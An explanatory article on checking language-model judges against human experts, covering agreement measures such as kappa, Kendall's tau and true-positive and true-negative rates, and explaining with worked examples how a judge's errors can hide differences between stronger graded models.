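# Tracking agreement between language-model judges and human experts as the graded models improve

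## How a judge is checked against experts, and why one check does not last

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Evaluators use judges because many outputs, such as discharge summaries, legal memos and travel articles, have no answer key that a script could mark them against. People can mark them, but they are slow and expensive. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of one verdict from a strong commercial judge at about 0.16 US cents.

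The saving from using a judge is worthwhile only if its verdicts match those of an expert, a person with professional competence in the task. Researchers therefore test the judge, usually once, by comparing its verdicts with human ones in what they call a meta-evaluation. The graded models are the models whose outputs the judge scores.

### What a judge does and how researchers validate it

The simplest judge gives a pass or a fail. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used judges of this kind to mark short answers to trivia questions as "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges award points on a rubric. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had judges give 0, 2 or 4 points according to how closely an answer matched a reference answer. A third kind of judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, and the evaluator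 uses the wins to calculate a win rate or a ranking. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators ask twice with the order swapped and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

To validate a judge, researchers have experts and the judge grade the same sample. Han and colleagues took 1,994 answers from four open-weight models and had three experts grade each one as wrong, partly right or right. The experts first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase. Then 54 candidate judges graded the same answers. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with each expert, averaged the three results, and compared the average with how well the experts agreed among themselves. Half of the judges, 27, were at least as consistent as a typical expert.

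Most validations are smaller. *STALE* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice that their stored memories are out of date. It checked its judge on 240 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the judge agreed with humans on 95.8% of them.

Whether a judge's rate of agreement with experts is good depends on how often experts agree with each other. On trivia answers, individual annotators in the study by Thakur and colleagues matched the majority vote 98.5% of the time. On open-ended chat, people agree on about 80% of comparisons. A judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time is therefore as good as another human on chat but clearly worse on trivia.

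### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can be misleading because two raters who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p_o* for the observed agreement and *p_e* for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict,

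kappa = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose experts approve 50 of 100 outputs, the judge also approves 50, and they match on 94. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88. Now suppose experts approve 95 of 100 and the judge approves all 100, including the five the experts rejected. Raw agreement is slightly higher, at 95%, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

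*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) re-validated its judge on five newer models. The judge's label for whether a response described its own method faithfully matched the human label in 102 of 105 cases. But the judge had called every response faithful, including the three that humans labeled unfaithful, so kappa was zero despite the high agreement.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about weaker and stronger models. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms, had two native speakers label the outputs of several models. On one task they agreed on 94.0% of outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, and the paper concludes that the fabrications of weaker models are easier to spot. But kappa was lower for Qwen (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 86% for Qwen's outputs and 47% for GPT-4.1's, so the labels for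 Qwen must have been very lopsided. A validation report should give both percent agreement and kappa, along with the share of outputs that each rater approved.

For scores on a scale, many studies report correlation instead, but correlation can stay high even when a judge is always too harsh. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the experts could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

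Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and only B and C are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

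### Single outputs and whole models

Item-level agreement measures whether the judge passes the same individual answers as the expert. System-level agreement measures whether the judge ranks whole models in the same order as the experts, or gives them the same average scores. Raw agreement and kappa usually describe items, and tau usually describes systems. High agreement at one level does not guarantee high agreement at the other.

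Two invented cases each involve three graded models and 100 answers per model. In the first, the judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, and this error rate is the same for good and bad answers and for all three models. In the second, the judge is right about every answer from models A and B but passes six bad answers from model C, perhaps because C writes well.

| | Experts approve (A, B, C) | Judge approves (A, B, C) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Tau |
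|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 80, 60, 40 | 62, 54, 46 | 70% | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Errors on one model | 82, 80, 78 | 82, 80, 84 | 98% | 0.94 | −0.33 |

The careless judge ranks the models in the correct order, though it shrinks the gaps between them, while the careful judge ranks the worst model first. Whether a judge's errors change the ranking depends on how evenly they fall across models and how far apart the models are to begin with.

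*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 judge set-ups score the answers of 63 models to 500 instructions, then compared the resulting model rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The best set-up reached a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, and the judges that did better on single items did not always rank the models better. Thakur and colleagues found that a small judge, Mistral 7B, ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did, although its item-level agreement was mediocre (66 on a chance-corrected scale where humans reached 96). They also found judges with raw agreement above 90% whose scores for a model were more than 10 points off.

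More recent work is less encouraging about rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. Item-level agreement was low for all five, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. The two judges with the highest kappas each ranked the models with a tau of 0.89, or 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The judge with the lowest kappa had a tau of 0.17, or 15 wrong pairs. Each comparison had one vote from an anonymous user, who may not have been an expert, so some of the item-level disagreement is surely noise in the votes that averages out over many comparisons. But the noise was the same for all five judges, and their rankings still differed greatly.

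A second judge cannot replace the human reference. Han and Kim cite an Arena team analysis of 1,460 comparisons from 2026, in which the human voter agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve judges were unanimous.

### The founding validation

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made language-model judges respectable. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects, and collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Some 58 people, mostly graduate students whom the researchers counted as experts, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

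With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The headline claim that a strong judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, is based on the figures that exclude ties.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on the same human labels and found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at one third. But with chance agreement at one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, very close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted. So most of the gap seems to come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Either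 way, the judges do much worse when they also have to recognise when two answers are equally good.

The choice of graded models also shaped the 2023 result. The six ranged from a raw base model that barely followed instructions to the best chatbot of the day. When Zheng and colleagues broke the results down by pair, agreement rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart. An average over such a mixed field says little about a contest between two close rivals, which is what most evaluators of leading models now care about. (The breakdown concerns the gap between two models. It does not show what happens when both are much stronger.)

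### What can change after the check

A validation result describes one judge, one set of graded models, one task and one group of experts. Results transfer poorly between tasks. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on the 2023 chat comparisons and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, a set of harder items with objectively correct answers. An evaluator can keep the task fixed, but the judge, the graded models and the experts can still change.

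As the graded models improve, the judge reads outputs unlike any in its validation sample, possibly with fewer and subtler mistakes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) warn in *PromptOps* that strong agreement on a fixed benchmark may not last once a judge is in use, even if the judge itself stays the same. However, their experiments concern shifts in customer-service conversations, not more capable models.

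The judge may also change. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate if the judge model changed. Zhang and Yang (2026) later found, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, that one routine update replaced 59% of the research proposals in a judge's top 30%, although the proposals were the same. Companies that host models sometimes make such updates without announcing them.

Finally, the experts' standards or ability to judge the outputs can change. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) revised their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. An expert who easily caught a 2023 chatbot's errors may miss those of a much stronger model.

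Loss of tracking means that differences in judge scores no longer reliably reflect differences in expert assessment. Judge drift is a change in how the judge scores the same outputs, caused by a new version, prompt or setting. Li uses "judge drift" in this sense, but Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement as the cases change, which is closer to loss of tracking.

A single agreement figure doesn't show why agreement changed. If agreement was 90% last year and is 82% on this year's models, the new outputs may be harder to judge, the provider may have replaced the judge model, or the experts may have become stricter. Kappa can also fall when the judge's error rates have not changed. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the outputs are good, but drops to 0.43 if better models raise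 that share to 95%.

Raw agreement can also rise while the judge stops detecting differences between models. Say that last year experts approved 70 of 100 outputs from one model and 50 of 100 from another, and the judge agreed with them on 90% of the outputs. This year, the experts approve 98 of 100 outputs from one new model and 92 of 100 from another, and the judge approves everything. Raw agreement has risen to 95%, but the judge gives both models a perfect score and misses the six-point difference between them. To find out what changed, an evaluator needs to vary one thing at a time, either by having the same judge and experts grade old and new outputs or by having the old and new judges grade the same outputs.

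## How a judge's errors change when the graded models get better

When the graded models improve, agreement can change because the judge grades more good outputs and fewer bad ones, or because it misjudges outputs more often. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes judge errors with three numbers that separate these two effects.

### Success rate, true-positive rate and true-negative rate

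The error model covers pass/fail grading and takes the expert's verdict as the truth.

- *b* is the graded model's true success rate, the share of its outputs that experts approve.
- *p* is the judge's true-positive rate. Of the outputs that experts approve, it is the share that the judge approves too.
- *q* is the judge's true-negative rate. Of the outputs that experts reject, it is the share that the judge rejects too.

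A judge wrongly rejects a share 1 − *p* of the good outputs and wrongly approves a share 1 − *q* of the bad ones. A perfect judge makes neither error, so *p* = *q* = 1.

The judge's score for a model is the share of outputs it approves, rightly or wrongly:

judge score = *bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*).

The judge and the expert agree when both approve or both reject:

agreement = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*.

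Judge bias is the judge's score minus the experts' score, *b*. It works out as

judge bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

Undeserved passes, (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*), raise the score, and undeserved fails, (1 − *p*)*b*, lower it. The two can cancel, so a judge with no bias may still be useless. For example, if experts approve 90% of a model's outputs and the judge approves 90% at random, then *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and the bias is zero.

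Dorner and colleagues define *p* and *q* separately for each graded model. The same judge might reject 10% of one model's good answers and 20% of another's.

### The same judge on a weaker and a stronger model

Suppose a judge with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7 grades 100 outputs from a model that succeeds half the time. The judge approves 45 of the 50 good outputs and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so it scores the model at 0.60, while the experts score it at 0.50. It agrees with the experts on the 45 good outputs it approved and the 35 bad ones it rejected, or 80% of the total. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

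Suppose the same judge now grades 100 outputs from a model that succeeds 90% of the time. It approves 81 of the 90 good outputs and 3 of the 10 bad ones, for a score of 0.84. Agreement is (81 + 7) / 100 = 88%. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, so kappa is 0.108 / 0.228 = 0.47. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but it has more good outputs to reject by mistake and fewer bad ones to approve by mistake.

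Finally, suppose the judge is less accurate on the stronger model's outputs and *p* falls to 0.8. It then approves 72 of the 90 good outputs, plus the same 3 bad ones.

| | *b* | *p* | *q* | Judge score | Agreement | Kappa | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Stronger model, error rates unchanged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 88% | 0.47 | −0.06 |
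| Stronger model, more good work rejected | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 79% | 0.30 | −0.15 |

The judge goes from overrating the weaker model by 10 points to underrating the stronger one by 15, so it shows a gap of 15 points between two models that experts put 40 points apart. An evaluator who tracked only raw agreement would probably miss this change, because agreement falls just from 80% to 79%. Kappa drops, but part of that drop would occur even if the judge's error rates stayed the same. To find out whether the judge has got worse, the evaluator has to estimate *p* and *q* for each model generation.

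The change of sign in the bias is plain arithmetic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates as an example and show that the bias is zero when

*b* = (1 − *q*) / (2 − *p* − *q*),

which here is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. This judge overrates every model below 75% and underrates every model above it.

If *p* and *q* are the same for two models, the gap between their judge scores is the true gap multiplied by *p* + *q* − 1 (Youden's J). In the example, J is 0.6, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24, and small differences become harder to tell from sampling noise.

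With stable error rates an evaluator can even undo the bias. Lee and colleagues recommend an old formula from epidemiology:

corrected score = (judge score + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1).

For the stronger model with unchanged error rates, this gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.90, which is correct. But if *p* has fallen to 0.8 and the evaluator still uses last year's 0.9, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.75. This is the same as the uncorrected score and still 15 points too low.

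A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, even when the judge and prompt stay the same. Lee and colleagues assume that keeping both fixed lets the error rates carry over from the human-labeled sample to the new outputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that could be chance. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler also found a case in which correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates reversed the comparison between them, with high apparent confidence.

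High agreement and a large bias also occur together in ordinary validation studies. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions about statutes. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who were not lawyers and worked from official answers. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the raters approved 72.0% and the judge only 62.1%, so the judge's score was about 10 points too low. From the published counts, *p* was 0.85 and *q* was 0.97. The judge often failed answers that were right but not specific enough. If a better model reached 90% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's score would be 13 points too low.

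### Why a judge may reject more good work

The simplest reason for *p* to fall is that the judge cannot answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions that finance professionals wrote, with reference answers. It added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the 2023 question set of Zheng and colleagues. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of these models then acted as judges, and the researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

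When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. For Phi-4, a smaller model, kappa fell from 0.67 to −0.08, slightly worse than guessing. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o an expert-written answer, its kappa on the questions it had failed rose to 0.83, so most of the problem was missing knowledge rather than questions that are harder for everyone to grade.

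As the graded models overtake the judge, a growing share of their correct answers will be to questions that the judge gets wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this leads judges to reject correct answers. Judges without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are grading. On hard problems their own solution is often wrong, and they then reject a correct answer because it differs. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of wrong rejections involved such a mistake.

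A judge may also penalise correct work because it is unfamiliar. An open-ended task may have many good answers, and a judge that looks for the usual one will mark down a better one that takes a different approach. Sometimes the judge cannot follow the work at all, for instance when a long proof leaves out several steps. A judge that fails such work will have a falling *p*, while one that passes it will have a falling *q*.

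### Why a judge may miss more errors

On the available evidence, *q* is the bigger worry. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model graded solutions from all 15 without an answer key. As the graded models got stronger, *p* rose slightly and *q* dropped sharply. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured *q* only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

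Their explanation is that weak models make errors that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake, so the judge finds nothing to object to.

In the worked example, this would mean roughly *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.25 for the stronger model. Agreement would again be 88%, as with unchanged error rates, and the bias would be only +0.03. But kappa would be 0.23 and J would be 0.2, so the judge would track the experts poorly, and two models five points apart on the experts' scale would be one point apart on the judge's. This is difficult to spot in a small validation sample, since 100 outputs from a model that succeeds 95% of the time include only about five bad ones from which to estimate *q*.

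Judges that give points have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts with their responses and found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale when the judges had no reference answer. If last year's models already got nearly full marks, the scale has little room to show an improvement.

The results of Zhou and colleagues refute the claim that *p* falls for strong models, but only if the tasks stay the same. They also found that *p* fell steadily as the problems got harder, while *q* showed no clear trend. Evaluators usually bring in harder tasks as models improve, because the old ones no longer separate the best models. The judge could well then face both subtler errors in the bad answers and good answers that it cannot confirm. However, the study's problems all had a single correct answer, and its strongest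 graded models are well behind those of late 2026. How far the pattern extends to essays or medical advice is an open question.

### The grader as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes a more general argument about graders that are worse than what they grade. Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs long-standing competitions for search systems. Human assessors create the answer key for these competitions by marking which documents are relevant to each query. Soboroff argues against the growing practice of having a language model write the key instead.

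A system gets the top score by reproducing the key exactly, so a system that is better than the key scores below the maximum. It must differ from the key somewhere, for example by finding a relevant document that the assessor missed, and each such difference counts as an error. Its score looks the same as that of a system that differs from the key because it is worse. If a language model wrote the key, that model's own answers get the top score, and newer models lose points wherever they improve on them.

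In the error model, a flawless graded model has *b* = 1, so its judge score is *p*. If *p* = 0.9, it scores 90% even though it makes no errors.

In an extreme example from 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues scored search systems by treating documents drawn at random from the systems' results as the relevant ones. This method ranked the best systems among the worst. Other researchers later explained that it rewarded documents that many systems had found, so a system lost points for finding what the rest had missed. Any sensible judge is less crude than a random draw, but one that prefers typical answers could make the same kind of mistake.

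As Soboroff notes, the ceiling also applies to human answer keys. The argument assumes that assessing a document and retrieving it are the same problem. That is plausible for search, where both require deciding whether a document is relevant. It is much less plausible for a crossword, where checking that a word fits is easier than finding it. Unlike a fixed key, a judge that reads an answer can also, in principle, recognise a better answer than it would have produced.

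### How better models can end up with lower scores

Besides imposing a ceiling, a judge can rank models that are strictly better than itself in exactly the reverse of their true order, as Dorner and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. The result applies to yes-or-no questions graded against the judge's own answers. "Strictly better" means that a model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong.

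Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A strictly better model that gets 85 right matches the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, so it scores 95%. A model that gets 95 right matches on 80 and 5, and scores 85%. A perfect model scores 80%. A model loses a point each time it corrects a mistake it shared with the judge. In the error model, *q* = 0 here, since the judge approves every wrong answer these models give. The judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time for all three models.

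With more than two possible answers, a model can give a different wrong answer from the judge, so the reversal may be only partial. But correcting a mistake still never raises the score of a model that is strictly better than the judge. The score falls if the judge made the same mistake and otherwise stays the same.

Dorner and colleagues illustrate the proposition on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used the answers of GPT-4, which is right on 84% of the questions, to grade Claude Sonnet and two made-up models, created by correcting enough of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 and by 10 points. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right 79% of the time, to grade the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not reversed.

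Strict superiority is a strong condition, and real models don't quite meet it. Dorner and colleagues defend it by citing earlier work in which the better of two classifiers was usually right on almost every example the worse one got right. They also show how much the ranking depends on shared mistakes. When they simulated a judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, the ranking on MMLU stayed almost perfect.

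Language models seem to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 cases in which one judge had given a wrong verdict on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three other judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. This compares judges with each other, so it is only indirect evidence that judges share mistakes with the models they grade. It also suggests that adding more language-model judges will remove fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

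Proposition 2 bounds a judge's bias by its agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts on a share *r* of the outputs is wrong on 1 − *r* of them. Its bias is largest when all of these errors go the same way, and can then reach 1 − *r* in either direction. Suppose agreement is 90% for two models, and the judge makes only lenient errors on the first and only harsh errors on the second. If their true rates are 70% and 85%, it will score them 80% and 75%, putting the worse model 5 points ahead when it is actually 15 points behind.

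Agreement alone therefore guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if they are more than 2(1 − *r*) apart, or 20 points at 90% agreement. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by a few points at most, so the guarantee would require agreement above 99% for every graded model, which very few judges come close to.

Both propositions describe worst cases. Proposition 2 only shows which outcomes are possible at a given level of agreement, and in practice a judge's errors rarely all favor one model over its rival. The best judge set-up tested by Gera and colleagues came nowhere near reversing the human ranking, though the models it ranked included weak ones as well as strong ones. The propositions matter most when the leading models are close together and at least as capable as the judge.

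### When grading is easier than doing the task

In the MMLU illustrations, the judge answers each question itself and the evaluator compares its answer with the graded model's, so grading is exactly as hard as doing the task. Most judges read the output before giving a verdict, and reading an output can be much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues accept this, and they intend their main theorem for tasks where judging and doing are about equally hard. Under that theorem, a judge no more accurate than the graded model can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

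Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to solve. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. On such tasks, a judge can remain reliable even when the graded model is far more capable.

For most other tasks, grading gets easier when the judge has information that the graded model did not have. Soboroff also allows for this exception, since an evaluator with privileged information can measure systems that lack it. This information is usually a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of *p* and *q*, on 500 test pairs. It was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. These figures convert to J values of 0.29, 0.70 and 0.84. If these rates held for all graded models,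 the unaided judge would show less than a third of the true gap between two models, and the judge with the reference would show more than four fifths. Part of the gain is mechanical, as the paper notes, because a correct answer to these questions repeats the reference.

References can even make up for a weak judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with expert-written answers could grade better than GPT-4o without them. But the reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with an expert's. With a reference altered to be subtly wrong, it fell to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct answers that didn't match it. The researchers also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or badly reasoned.

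A single reference is also a poor guide when many answers are acceptable. On summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs that giving the judge a reference made it flag correct sentences as errors, though the effect was within noise under one of the two scoring methods.

For longer answers, experts can write a rubric instead. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* proposes that experts decide what information an answer must contain, and that a language model only check whether each piece is there. People find this checking tedious and models do it reliably, but models are poor at deciding what matters. According to the same paper, the difficulty is getting experts to think critically about the list instead of approving a draft without scrutiny.

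A judge can still make errors when applying a detailed rubric. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), experts and judges scored students' mathematics solutions against the same rubric. In the paper's examples, the experts gave points only for required steps that the student had completed, while the judges were more generous when a solution looked plausible or ended with the right answer. In two of the examples, the judge correctly identified the student's main mistake but still gave too many points.

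References and rubrics keep agreement high as long as good outputs look roughly as the experts expected. A stronger model may find a valid method that the rubric doesn't list, or include a relevant fact that the rubric's author didn't know. The judge will then mark the output down, *p* will fall, and the judge will be limited by what the rubric's author knew. Someone has to notice this and revise the material, which takes time. Each question and answer in the finance set of Krumdick and colleagues took about an hour to write and check.

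## Measuring agreement separately for weaker and stronger models

To find out whether a judge still works on the newest models, an evaluator has to measure its error rates on those models alone. Most validations mix the outputs of several graded models and report one figure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic verifiers that developers use in training, finds a similar habit there. Almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, so they may understate how many bad outputs a verifier passes once the model in training has changed. (Nobody has yet measured this directly during training.)

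### The procedure

1. Order the graded models by a capability measure that does not come from the judge. Scores on a test with an answer key will do, or win rates from expert comparisons on other tasks. If the judge's own scores set the order, models that it overrates end up in too high a level.
2. Divide the models into levels before looking at any verdicts. Three levels are usually enough. Each should include models from more than one developer, because otherwise a judge that favours its own relatives may appear to fail on strong models in general.
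3. Sample outputs at random within each level, using the same tasks at every level.
4. Have experts grade the outputs without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. At every level, at least two experts should grade some of the same outputs independently.
5. For each level, report *p*, *q*, judge bias and human-human agreement, all with confidence intervals. Outputs for the same task tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks than single outputs.
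6. Test whether the judge's errors depend on capability. With two or three levels, calculate the difference in *q* between the top and bottom levels, with an interval, and do the same for *p*. With ten or more models, a logistic regression makes better use of the data. It takes only the outputs that experts rejected and predicts whether the judge approved them from the model's capability, its developer and the task. A second regression, on the outputs that experts approved, does the same for *p*.

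The tasks have to match because difficulty itself has a large effect. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the strong models had received harder tasks, *p* would have fallen for them regardless of their capability.

Zhou and colleagues also balanced their sample by drawing, where possible, four right and four wrong answers per problem from each model, so that even the strongest models contributed plenty of errors. They could do this because answer keys had already identified the errors. Where only an expert can recognise a bad output, the evaluator has to pay experts to grade many good outputs to find a bad one.

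Judge error can also depend on the quality of the individual output rather than on the model that wrote it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without a reference solution or marking scheme scored proofs an average of 1.7 points too high when humans had given them 0 to 2. Such a judge will overrate weak models because they write more bad proofs. The evaluator can test whether capability has a further effect by adding the expert's score for each output to the regression. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, though, since the judge will also appear to overrate a proof that a human mistakenly marked too low.

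### What a pooled figure hides

Suppose experts and a judge grade 200 outputs at each of three levels.

| Level | Experts approve / reject | *p* | *q* (95% interval) | Judge bias | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 / 120 | 0.95 | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) | +4.0 points | 92.0% |
| Middle | 140 / 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 (0.68–0.88) | +2.5 points | 90.5% |
| Strong | 180 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.20 (0.08–0.42) | +3.5 points | 87.5% |
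| Pooled | 400 / 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) | +3.3 points | 90.0% |

The judge passes 16 of the 20 bad outputs from the strong models, yet the pooled results look good, with agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.77. Even the pooled *q* is 0.80, because the strong models supply only a tenth of the bad outputs. Judge bias by level doesn't reveal the failure either, since strong models produce few bad outputs for the judge to pass. Only *q* by level reveals it, and the interval for the strong models is wide because it depends on 20 outputs.

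Even in a large and careful study, a judge's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' because its errors largely cancel out. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 university-level mathematical proofs by five models, and seven judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The judge DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

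The direction of the bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, several judges were far too generous, one of them by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that leave routine steps unstated, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.14 too harsh. Although the study was large, it provided little evidence about the judges' *q* on the strongest model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, because the experts passed 86.4% of its proofs on 272 problems, leaving only about 37 failed proofs.

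Many validations don't measure agreement separately for each graded model. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had judges and experts mark the responses of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks against a rubric, then pooled all the grades. The chosen judge, o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, who had a kappa of 0.589 with each other. That is a good result for the two models together, but the pooled kappa would be much the same if the judge agreed with the experts somewhat more on one model and somewhat less on the other.

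Pooling across tasks causes similar problems. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language-model judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Each panel was highly consistent over all the items, but agreement among the model judges dropped sharply on the open-ended benchmarks, which cover chat answers and summaries.

A judge can also disagree with human raters mainly about the weaker outputs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares source code that a program reconstructed from finished software with the same code after a language model tidied it up. A judge and a human rater each preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the gap between the human's. Nearly all of the disagreement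 was about the raw versions. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot settle which of the two was wrong, but it shows that a judge and a human can agree on a ranking and still disagree widely about how much better one set of outputs is.

If a judge's error rates differ between weaker and stronger models, an evaluator can correct the scores separately for each level. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimate that accounts for the judge's error rates and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

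### False alarms

Agreement can fall for the strongest models even though the judge is as good as before. One cause is that kappa drops when few bad outputs are left, as described earlier. The error rates *p* and *q* and Youden's J avoid this problem because *p* is calculated only from good outputs and *q* only from bad ones. As failures get rarer, *q* and J become less precise, but they do not shift systematically.

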